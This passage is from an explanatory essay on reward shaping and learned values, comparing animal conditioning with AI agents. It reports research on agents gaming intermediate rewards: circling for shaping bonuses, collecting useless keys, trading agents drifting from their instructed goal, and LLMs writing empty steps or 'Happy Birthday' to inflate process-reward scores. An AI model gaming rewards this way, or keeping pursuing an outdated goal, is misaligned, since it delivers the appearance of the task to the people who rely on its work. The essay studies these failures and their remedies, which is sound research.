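Experimenters find it hard to tell whether a signal has value apart from food, because they can't directly observe what an animal counts as a reward. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that produced the temporal-difference rule, the designer writes the reward function. The designer can therefore add a reward for an intermediate step and work out exactly how the best behaviour changes. The mathematics shows what would follow if a secondary reward became valued for itself, but not whether this happens in animals.

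### Two kinds of shaping

Computer scientists borrowed the word "shaping" from animal training. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, drew on behavioural psychology when they trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) point out in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that the word now often means different things in the two fields. Animal trainers use it for reinforcing closer and closer approximations to the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, it usually means adding a reward to the task's own reward, so that the learner receives a single total.

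Once the dog reliably turned towards the cupboard, Skinner's trainer required it to do more for a scrap of food, so it couldn't keep collecting scraps for a half-finished performance. A shaping reward, by contrast, is added to the reward for finishing, and the learner can keep collecting it until the designer removes it.

A shaping reward also differs from a click that has gained value through learning. In the formula from the first section, a signal is worth *c* + *p* × *f*, where *p* × *f* is the food the animal expects and *c* is any value the signal has apart from food. A learned value is an estimate of *p* × *f*, so the signal remains a means to food. A designer who rewards a learner for reaching a halfway point sets *c* above zero, and that reward is part of what the learner is trained to maximise.

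### A payment for getting halfway

Suppose an agent starts at A, where its only move is to B. From B it can go to a goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, or back to A, which gives no reward. To speed up learning, the designer adds a reward of *b* every time the agent enters B. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ.

Starting from A, the agent can finish or circle for ever:

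finishing = *b* + 10γ

circling = *b* + γ²*b* + γ⁴*b* + … = *b*/(1 − γ²)

Circling is better when *b* is greater than 10(1 − γ²)/γ. This threshold is about 2.1 when γ is 0.9 but only about 0.2 when γ is 0.99, because an agent with a higher γ gives more weight to later visits to B.

If *b* is 3 and γ is 0.9, circling is worth 15.8 and finishing is worth 12. An agent that circles passes Test 4 because it gives up a goal worth 10 for rewards of 3, and it isn't mistaken about what it is losing. It would also pass Test 3, because any positive *b* would keep it circling if the goal became worthless.

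Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent did something similar. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. According to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It was rewarded for the part of each circle that took it towards the goal and wasn't punished for the rest.

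Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe the bicycle as circling near the goal instead. They also describe a football-playing robot that was rewarded for touching the ball. It learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate, presumably because each tiny contact counted as another touch.

### Payments that the agent has to give back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential when it moves from *s* to *s*′:

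*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

In the example, let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 3.33 at B and zero at A and the goal. Entering B gives a reward of 0.9 × 3.33, or 3, as before. Leaving B now gives a penalty of 3.33, whichever way the agent goes. The penalty comes one step after the reward, so its discounted value from A is 0.9 × 3.33, which is also 3. The two cancel, and the agent gains nothing by circling. Finishing is worth 3 + 0.9 × (10 − 3.33), or 9, the same as before the designer added shaping.

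The same cancellation happens on any route. Over a run of *N* steps through states *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on, the discounted shaping rewards are:

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The amount added for entering *s*₁ cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it, and the same happens at every other intermediate state. The total shaping reward is therefore γᴺΦ(*s*_N) − Φ(*s*₀). If the run never ends and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero. The second depends only on where the agent starts, which it can't choose. Shaping therefore changes the total for every policy, or way of behaving, by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

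Klassen presents Ng and colleagues' proof of the same result, which works one state at a time. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then behaves as well as possible. Subtracting Φ(*s*) from every *Q*(*s*, *a*) gives the correct values for the shaped task. Every action available in a state has the same amount subtracted, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

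If γ is 1, so that later rewards count in full, the proof requires that every policy eventually reach a final state that gives no further reward, and that the potential there be zero. The proof doesn't cover the A–B task when γ is 1, because an agent could circle forever without reaching a final state.

Tasks with several possible endings need extra care even when γ is below 1. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of zero and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If γ is 0.9 and the agent starts one step away with a potential of zero, its total reward with shaping is 900 for reaching the first state and 109 for reaching the second. The agent never leaves the first state, so it never loses the shaping reward it gained by arriving.

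Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. The agent then loses reward on its last step equal to the potential of the state it leaves.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from changes such as doubling every reward, potential-based shaping is the only kind guaranteed to preserve the best policies without further assumptions about the task. Other kinds can still be harmless in a particular task. With γ at 0.9, for example, a fixed reward of 1 for entering B does no harm when the goal is worth 10, but if the goal were worth only 4, any fixed reward above about 0.84 would make the agent circle. A designer therefore needs to know quite a lot about the task to use a fixed reward safely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward function that preserve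 the best policies in a given task.

### Shaping rewards as starting estimates

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates. The proof compares two learners that estimate *Q* for each action. One starts with ordinary estimates and receives shaping rewards, while the other receives no shaping rewards but starts with each state's estimates raised by that state's potential.

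Suppose the potential is 5 at B and zero elsewhere, γ is 0.9, and the first learner starts with every estimate at zero. When it moves from A to B, it receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 5, which is 4.5 more than it estimated. The second learner receives nothing, but it already estimates the value of B at 5, which discounts to 4.5, so the move is also 4.5 better than it estimated. Both learners correct their estimates by the same amount.

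Wiewiora proved that this continues as long as the two learners have the same experiences. They also choose each action with the same probability if their choices depend only on the differences between their estimates for the actions available in a state. Most common methods of choosing actions meet this condition.

A potential-based reward therefore never becomes valued for itself, even though the learner actually receives it. It has the same effect as an initial belief that B leads to something good, which experience can correct. A dog that expected food after a click before its first lesson would be in a similar position. A fixed reward of *b* is not equivalent to any initial belief, because it changes the values that the learner eventually settles on.

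Wiewiora's result also helps explain why a click with a learned value can speed up learning without trapping the learner in a loop of actions that earn clicks but no food. In the temporal-difference rule, the error is *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*), where *r* is the reward and *V* is the learned value of a state. The last two terms have the same form as a potential-based shaping reward, with *V* in place of Φ. The learner gains when it hears a click that predicts food, and loses the same amount if it leaves without food.

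The most helpful potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. With γ at 0.9 and no shaping, that value is 9 at A and 10 at B. If the designer uses these values as potentials, moving from A to B gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. Moving from B to the goal gives 10 − 10 = 0, but turning back to A gives −1.9, so the agent can avoid turning back by looking one step ahead.

A designer who knew the true values wouldn't need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is usually a guess. Ng and colleagues tried a guessed potential in a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order. They based it on the number of flags collected and an estimate of how many steps the whole task would take. Forbes and colleagues report that shaping helped the agent learn faster.

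A poor guess at the potential leaves the best policy unchanged but can make it much harder to find. Wiewiora notes that when starting estimates are too low, the time a learner needs to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, accept this risk to reduce computation. They have a small AI model compare pairs of images from robot tasks and judge which is closer to the goal, then learn a potential from its answers. Wrong answers reduce the benefit of shaping but don't change the robot's goal.

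Müller and Kudenko also keep the potential below 0.9 when the reward for reaching the goal is 1. The agent's potential is subtracted from its reward when it reaches the goal, and they want the last step to still give a positive reward. The theorem doesn't require this, but a learner that has only just found the goal needs a reason to return to it.

Researchers have extended the theorem to potentials that change over time, although Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't hold for them. Other extensions have been flawed. For example, Forbes and colleagues describe a 2015 method for converting any shaping reward into a potential that also depended on the agent's actions. Behboudian and colleagues later proved that the method preserved the best choice only for the first action in a run.

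### When slight confusion gives the worst outcome

A state's value works well as a potential function in reward shaping, but it can work very badly as a reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) studied reward functions that include some of a state's value, so that the agent is rewarded just for being in a state from which it can expect high reward later.

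The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches a halfway state, where the reward is −1. From there it can move to the goal, where it receives a large reward *M* and then returns to the common state. It can also stay in the halfway state indefinitely, which is the worst possible behaviour, with an average reward of −1.

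Let *M* be 20 and ε be 1/15. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, one in the halfway state and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 in 17 steps, an average of 1.12 per step.

The value of a state is how much better it is to start there than elsewhere. If we set the common state's value to zero, the halfway state's value is 16.76 and the goal's is 18.88. The halfway state has a high value despite its penalty because it is one step from a reward of 20, and an agent in the common state needs an average of 15 steps to reach the halfway state.

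Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function conflates reward and value if it is a mixture of the two:

mixed reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

They allow the mixture to be rescaled or shifted by a constant, since neither changes which policy is best. They call β the degree of conflation, which is 0 when the reward function is correct and 1 when it consists entirely of value. With β at 0.1, the halfway state appears to give a reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 16.76, or 0.78.

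| Degree of conflation (β) | Apparent average for staying halfway | Apparent average for moving on | True average of the choice that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 2.55 | 1.31 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 2.10 | −1.00 |

The best choice changes when β passes about 0.13. The agent's behaviour is perfect below that value and as bad as possible above it. If *M* is 100 and ε is 0.01, the change comes at about 0.02.

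Marklund and colleagues proved that, for any fixed degree of conflation above zero, the best policy under the mixed reward has the worst true outcome if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. In any one version of the task where moving on is better than staying in the common state, a small enough degree of conflation does no harm (second row of the table), but no single degree above zero is safe for all versions. Their proof uses an *M* above 900 when β is at least 0.1, though the table shows that much smaller rewards can be enough.

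Conflation is so harmful here because the agent never has to give back the rewards it collects in the halfway state. If the designer used the same values as potentials, the agent would receive 16.76 once for entering the halfway state and nothing extra for staying there, so it would still lose 1 on every step.

According to Marklund and colleagues, conflation is dangerous when the agent can't often visit the states with high rewards but can often visit other states that have a high value and give much less reward than average. The A–B task is similar, because the agent can reach the goal only once but can return to B every second step.

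These conditions suggest a version of Test 4 that could detect even a small value. An experimenter could let the animal either stay and receive a signal on every step, or leave to eat and then wait a long time for the next signal. If a full round takes *N* steps and includes one signal and one meal, staying is better when *c* is greater than *f*/(*N* − 1). With 17 steps per round, staying is better if the signal is worth more than a sixteenth of a meal, while an animal that wanted only food would always leave. However, a hungry animal might pay little attention to a wait that comes after the meal, and the signal might lose its appeal when repeated so often.

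### How rewards learned from choices can confuse the two

Designers often struggle to write a reward function by hand, so they infer one from people's choices. In a common method, people watch two short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer. The designer then looks for rewards that would explain their answers, assuming that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward.

People also think about what will happen after the clip ends. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. To help her, an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

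Marklund and Van Roy had earlier proposed a model of how people choose between two clips in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). In their model, people add the rewards within each clip to the value of the state in which it ends. The larger the difference between the two totals, the more likely they are to choose the clip with the higher total.

A person is shown two clips from the three-state task, both starting in the common state. In one the agent stays there, and in the other it reaches the halfway state. The person will almost certainly prefer the second, because the goal is now one step away. But the designer assumes that people care only about rewards within the clip, and so concludes that the halfway state itself is rewarding.

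Marklund and colleagues proved that with unlimited data from one-step comparisons like this, the learned reward is identical to the value, apart from a constant, as long as the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states. The last row of the table, where β is 1, shows this case. With ε at 1/15, the agent then gets stuck in the halfway state whenever *M* is above about 1.08. The goal is worth reaching only when *M* is above 1, so the method fails in almost every such case. According to Marklund and colleagues, longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, which still leads to severe failure.

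Another hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to put off washing their hands for a minute, and then for longer and longer periods. An AI that learned to treat each short delay as a reward might keep asking for one-minute delays, because a cured patient would leave and provide no more of them. Trained game-playing agents have got stuck on intermediate steps in a similar way.

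The theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state task, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general version for future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of true reward and value. Their results on learning from choices depend on people judging the future correctly and choosing as the model assumes.

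Designers can avoid the problem by having the agent choose whichever action it expects the trainer to praise most at that moment, rather than trying to maximise total praise over time. Knox and colleagues designed their agent this way because they suggest that a trainer's praise already reflects an action's long-term effects. A draughts teacher, for example, might criticise a move that loses nothing immediately but leads to defeat.

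The A–B task shows why this matters. With γ at 0.9, a trainer whose praise matched the long-term value of each move would give 9 for going to B, 10 for finishing and 8.1 for turning back. An agent that took the most praised action at B would finish. But an agent that maximised its discounted total of praise would keep circling, because that would earn it about 86, compared with 18 for finishing.

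A designer can also reward each action by its advantage, which measures how much worse it is than the best available action. In the A–B task, the advantages are zero for the two correct moves and −1.9 for turning back, the same as the intermediate rewards when the designer used the true values as potentials. Marklund and colleagues note that using exact advantages as rewards preserves the best policies, but that in experiments by Knox and other co-workers, agents often did poorly when the learned rewards only approximated the advantages. In the A–B task, the agent would start circling again if the learned reward for entering B were more than about 2.1 too high, the same threshold as for a flat reward.

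## Experiments with artificial agents trained on intermediate rewards

The theorems describe the best behaviour under a given reward function, but a real agent learns from limited experience and may learn to behave differently. Experiments with trained agents are therefore more like the animal experiments, except that the experimenter knows exactly what earned the agent a reward and can switch off its learning.

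### Three predictions from the animal experiments

Dogs and horses stopped responding for clicks once food no longer followed, as the temporal-difference rule predicts. An artificial agent that keeps learning after the final reward stops should likewise give up the steps that used to lead to it. But engineers often freeze an agent after training, so that later experience doesn't change its policy. A frozen agent should keep taking those steps for as long as it runs. This shouldn't count as passing Test 2, which applies only to learners that can find out that the final reward has stopped.

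Rats pressed a lever for a cue even after illness had put them off the food it signalled. A model-free agent, which stores only cached values, should do the same. A model-based agent learns what leads to what, so it can work out that a means has become useless. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), researchers have used these two kinds of agent to formalise habits and goal-directed actions. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that newer accounts attribute habits to repetition instead. An agent that persists after the reward has lost its value may therefore be relying on an outdated cached value or just repeating itself.

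The Brelands' animals slipped back into their species' own ways of getting food. A language model also has plenty of behaviour before anyone rewards it, learned from a vast amount of text. By analogy, some of this behaviour should intrude around objects connected with reward. This prediction is much looser than the other two, because a language model has no instincts and doesn't eat.

### Surplus keys

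*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration of an agent pursuing a means to a reward beyond the point where it was useful. The agent moved through computer-generated mazes containing keys and chests. It picked up any key it reached, and opening a chest used up one key. It earned rewards only for opening chests, not for picking up keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could be used to open a chest. In the test mazes, there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

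The frozen agent routinely collected all the keys in the test mazes before opening the last chests. Occasionally it left chests unopened and spent the rest of a run trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed which keys it was already carrying.

The agent seems to pass Test 4, because it delayed or lost rewards to get keys. Suppose an agent has three keys and could open three chests immediately, but first collects seven more keys at five steps each. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 35-step delay reduces the value of the chests by about 30%. Collecting the extra keys would be worthwhile only if each was worth at least 0.15 of a chest for its own sake.

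The agent had no chance to learn that collecting surplus keys lost it anything, because in the training mazes it was right to pick up every key. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the goal of opening chests with a goal that also rewards keys for their own sake. The two goals lead to nearly the same behaviour in most mazes with three keys and ten chests, but to different behaviour in most mazes with ten keys and three chests. An agent trained only where keys are scarce therefore has little reason to learn one goal rather than the other. The reward as written gave nothing for surplus keys, so it can't explain why the agent collected them. The agent may have come to value keys for themselves, but an outdated estimate of their usefulness or a habit of grabbing them would explain the behaviour equally well.

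In another game in the same paper, there was always a coin at the right-hand end of each training level. The agent learned to run there and generally ignored the coin when the experimenters moved it. Agents did much better if the coin had been placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. This suggests that a little corrective experience could make a big difference, but these agents had that experience during training, and we don't know how quickly an agent that already collected surplus keys would stop if it could learn again.

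In the coin game, the agent had one network that chose actions and another that estimated value, so the experimenters could read its stored values directly, which nobody can do in a rat. These values were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. But when the experimenters let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases, away from the place with the highest stored value. Stored values therefore can't fully explain the agent's behavior. It had also learned a way of acting that no longer followed its value estimates, which is close to what Mill meant by habit.

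### When the caregiver leaves

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) let an agent keep learning after its main reward stopped. The agent moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. It received a penalty of 0.045 for each move forward and a reward of 0.4 from a simulated caregiver for reaching a green square. After 6,000 episodes of 20 steps each, the caregiver stopped giving rewards. The agent soon stopped going to the square, as we would expect of a learner that can correct its estimates.

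The agent had a stronger incentive to stop than a dog that hears clicks without getting food. A trip of four moves had given it a net reward of 0.22 (0.4 − 0.18), but now it only lost 0.18. The penalty for moving probably made the behaviour disappear faster.

A second agent also had a network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. When the caregiver left, the agent received the network's predictions as rewards instead. It kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed, so it passed Test 2.

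The way the reward was defined explains this completely. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built the agent to treat these predictions as rewards, and they trained the network only on what the caregiver had given while present. If the network had also learned from the absence of rewards after the caregiver left, its predictions would presumably have faded, as the value of a click does. The experiment implements Rigoli's idea that learned values can enter the reward function. It shows that a learner built this way would keep its acquired ends, but it doesn't show that animals are built this way.

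The study also compared agents that kept learning with frozen agents, which could no longer adapt their behaviour. After training with one obstacle, a frozen agent could still reach the square in some grids with five. An agent that kept learning from its internal reward did better (*p* < 0.05), and its results did not differ significantly from those of an agent that learned from the caregiver's true rewards (*p* = 0.32).

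The internal reward was only as reliable as the network that produced it. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the square less often. It had learned to move in loops that the faulty network rewarded. The agent in the previous section's A–B task circled for a similar reason, but there the designer had deliberately rewarded the halfway point.

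In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the square. A boulder blocked the second player's path, so the agent had to move it. With the internal reward, the agent kept helping after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a real caregiver might praise the agent as soon as it moved the boulder. An agent that took this praise literally would learn that moving boulders was the goal. We could then test whether it would move a boulder with nobody on the other side.

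### Making the end worthless

A learner that stores only values will, by definition, persist after devaluation. It is harder to tell whether a particular neural network is that kind of learner. The most obvious experiment is to stop rewarding chests and test the frozen key-collecting agent again, but this can't answer the question. The agent would still collect keys, because any frozen agent would behave as it did before when the reward isn't part of what it sees. A rat that has eaten its fill feels full, whereas this agent would have no sign that anything had changed.

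A fairer test would put a lamp on the screen to show whether chests currently gave a reward. In training, the agent would see the "no reward" lamp only in mazes where it was already carrying keys, so it could learn to leave those chests alone. The experimenter would then stop training the agent and show it the same lamp in a maze with keys on the floor. To ignore the keys, the agent would have to combine two things it had learned separately, as the rats had to combine what the cue meant with what they had learned about the food.

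*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a machine version of the devaluation experiment, and warns that the agent's behaviour would reveal little without interventions on the agent. It also warns that long training may not create habits, because De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy people by training them far more than necessary and failed each time.

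Language models make a related test easier, because an experimenter can simply tell them when a means has served its purpose.

### Trading agents that had to change goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. They told the models to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, but to maximise profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. The models then had to detect that it had reached that size, buy low-emission stocks and sell high-emission ones. The researchers were looking for early signs of what they call intrinsification, in which an AI system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one.

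In the algebra of the four tests, *p* falls to zero when the fund reaches its target, because more profit no longer helps the model with its real goal. A model that keeps pursuing profit after that seems to pass Test 2. It also seems to pass Test 4, because it gives up lower emissions for more profit.

The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a run that had no profit phase. If a model put 80% of its available money into low-emission stocks in the comparison run but only 60% after the profit phase, it scored 0.2. They gave a separate score for failure to sell the old stocks.

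All four models drifted further from their goal after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for purchases never rose above zero in 240 runs, including runs in which messages from investors and others urged it to pursue profit. Without such messages, Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly bought the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the old ones. If Haiku had come to value profit for its own sake, we would expect it to also keep buying profitable stocks.

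Arike and colleagues then tried to find out why models drifted. When they replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token of the same total length, most models drifted much less, so the distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. They also replaced all of the models' actions in the profit phase with random strings. The more strings the record contained, the more the models drifted.

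This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier replies, which is a kind of habit. They probably had not come to value random strings. The evidence is not conclusive, because most of the correlations between drift in this test and drift in the main experiment were not statistically significant.

At the end of the runs with added pressure, the models that drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong goal when asked. They may have adopted profit as an end, but a model that copies patterns in its context might also infer its goal from its own record of buying profitable stocks.

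Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and swapped the goals, so that low emissions were the means and profit the end. The newer models consistently identified when to change goals. GPT-4o mini had not, which probably explains some of its drift. Most of the newer models then drifted little, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted more, even though they seemed to identify the right goal.

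The researchers also had newer models take over from GPT-4o mini partway through, and many continued its drift. After a 32-step emissions phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of zero within ten steps. The others generally put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. These models had only read a record of another model pursuing low emissions, so it is unlikely that they drifted because working towards a means had turned it into an end.

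These models were effectively frozen during the simulation, so none of them learned from rewards. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about conditioned reinforcement, though they show that a record of past behaviour can lead a model to keep using a means after it stops being useful.

### A key with no door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the behaviour closest to instinctive drift. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key.

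The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, where one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

The 75% figure is less striking than it looks. On an open grid, up to half of the moves from any square bring the agent closer to a given object. If the key is on the far side of the grid from the goal, a step away from the goal will often be a step towards the key. We would need to know how often the model mistakenly moved in the same direction when there was no key.

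The two-route result is more convincing. If the runs were independent, a model that chose routes at random would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking up the key in at least 67 of 100 runs. The trained model could still have preferred the route with the key for another reason, such as a tendency to go left. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, but with about 100 runs of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance.

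The key therefore barely meets Test 4. On the two-route grids, the model lost nothing by taking the route with the key. On the other grids, a detour added some steps, but the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. The experiment gave no rewards, so the reward as written can't explain why the model was drawn to the key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress, perhaps because it has learned about games in which players need keys. The behaviour could also come from confusion about the prompt, which described in detail how keys open doors and told the model to fetch the key first if a door was in the way. A model that reasoned carelessly could have taken this as an instruction to fetch the key even when no door was in the way. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping the rules but calling the object a pebble, or by keeping the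 key and leaving out the rules.

The comparison with the Brelands' raccoon is imperfect in several ways. The raccoon had already earned food by picking up coins before it began to cling to them, whereas the language model had never received a reward after picking up a key in this experiment. The raccoon also handled the coin as if it were food, but there is no sign that the model mistook the key for the goal. The tendencies the model brought to the task were also learned, and if its earlier training included rewards for finding keys, the key could even be an ordinary conditioned reinforcer.

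A closer test of the analogy would be to reward a model repeatedly for a task involving some object and measure whether its old behaviors toward that object became more frequent even as they reduced its rewards.

### Language models rewarded for each step

Developers often train language models on mathematics problems by rewarding correct final answers. Because this gives the model only one reward per solution, some also use a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that a model could learn to collect these scores without solving the problem.

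Their small language model began to write many short steps. Asked for a term in a sequence of numbers, it started with steps such as "Understand pattern" (which scored 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97), and ended with single words and an emoji. This solution earned a total reward of over 146. In the main training set-up, a correct answer earned 5, so six empty steps with scores like the first two were worth more than getting the problem right.

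The way the researchers trained the scoring model explains why empty steps might score well. They had another model try to finish each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. If each attempt has a one in four chance of success, the step has a 90% chance of being labelled correct. A step that adds nothing leaves the chance of success unchanged, so it can get a high score merely for following good steps. The score is therefore closer to an estimate of value than to a reward, and using it as a reward creates the kind of confusion that Marklund and colleagues analysed.

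Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any positive result to zero, so good steps earn nothing and bad steps lose reward. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. If five steps score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, their sum is 4.78. Under Delta the steps earn 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.94 and 0, with nothing for the last step because its reward depends only on whether the answer is right. The total is 0.98, and adding more steps wouldn't raise it because the intermediate scores cancel, as in potential-based shaping.

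| Reward used in training | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answers and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answers and step scores with both | 31.4% |

The 11.2% figure comes from early in training, before performance got even worse. The remedies prevented the damage, but even with both, the step scores added less than one percentage point to what the model achieved with correct answers alone.

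The model that wrote empty steps clearly passes Test 4, because it gave up correct answers that would still have earned a reward. But the reward as written fully explains this, since steps were rewarded for their own sake from the start of training and the model found an easy way to produce them. This was not confusion on the model's part, because it was getting more of exactly what its training rewarded. The raccoon, by contrast, got no extra food for rubbing its coins.

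Later work found the same problem in other forms. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed adding up the scores for each step of a solution. With summed scores, their model learned to write out plans without solving anything, and training collapsed by training step 25. When they judged each solution by its lowest-scoring step instead, training went well for over 200 training steps, but by training step 270 the model was exploiting the scores again. It eventually gave replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", which the scoring model rated highly.

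The best remedy was to check some of the final answers. Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers for about a tenth of the problems and used step scores for all of them. Their strongest model then averaged 53.3% on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 49.3% with step scores alone and 48.3% with correct answers for every problem but no step scores. A small amount of the real reward kept the intermediate one useful, much as occasional food kept pigeons working for brief flashes of light, but for a different reason. The food maintained the value of the flashes, whereas checking answers meant that the model lost reward if it pursued step scores at the expense of correct answers.

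In an example from *ScalePRM* (2025), a model first solved a problem in 19 steps and later took 39, after learning to split simple sums into several calculations. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that repeated the same critique, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. In *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), models trained on step scores earned more than 0.9 out of 1 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists Clip and Delta among the remedies.

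These models would also be well suited to testing whether an acquired behaviour fades. An experimenter could make two copies of a model that had learned to write empty steps, freeze one, and keep training the other with rewards only for correct answers. The frozen copy should keep writing empty steps. If the other copy also kept writing them after long training, even when they led to wrong answers, the old reward could no longer explain the behaviour. The experimenter would still have to rule out habit, and check that the model solved enough problems to learn that empty steps made correct answers less likely.
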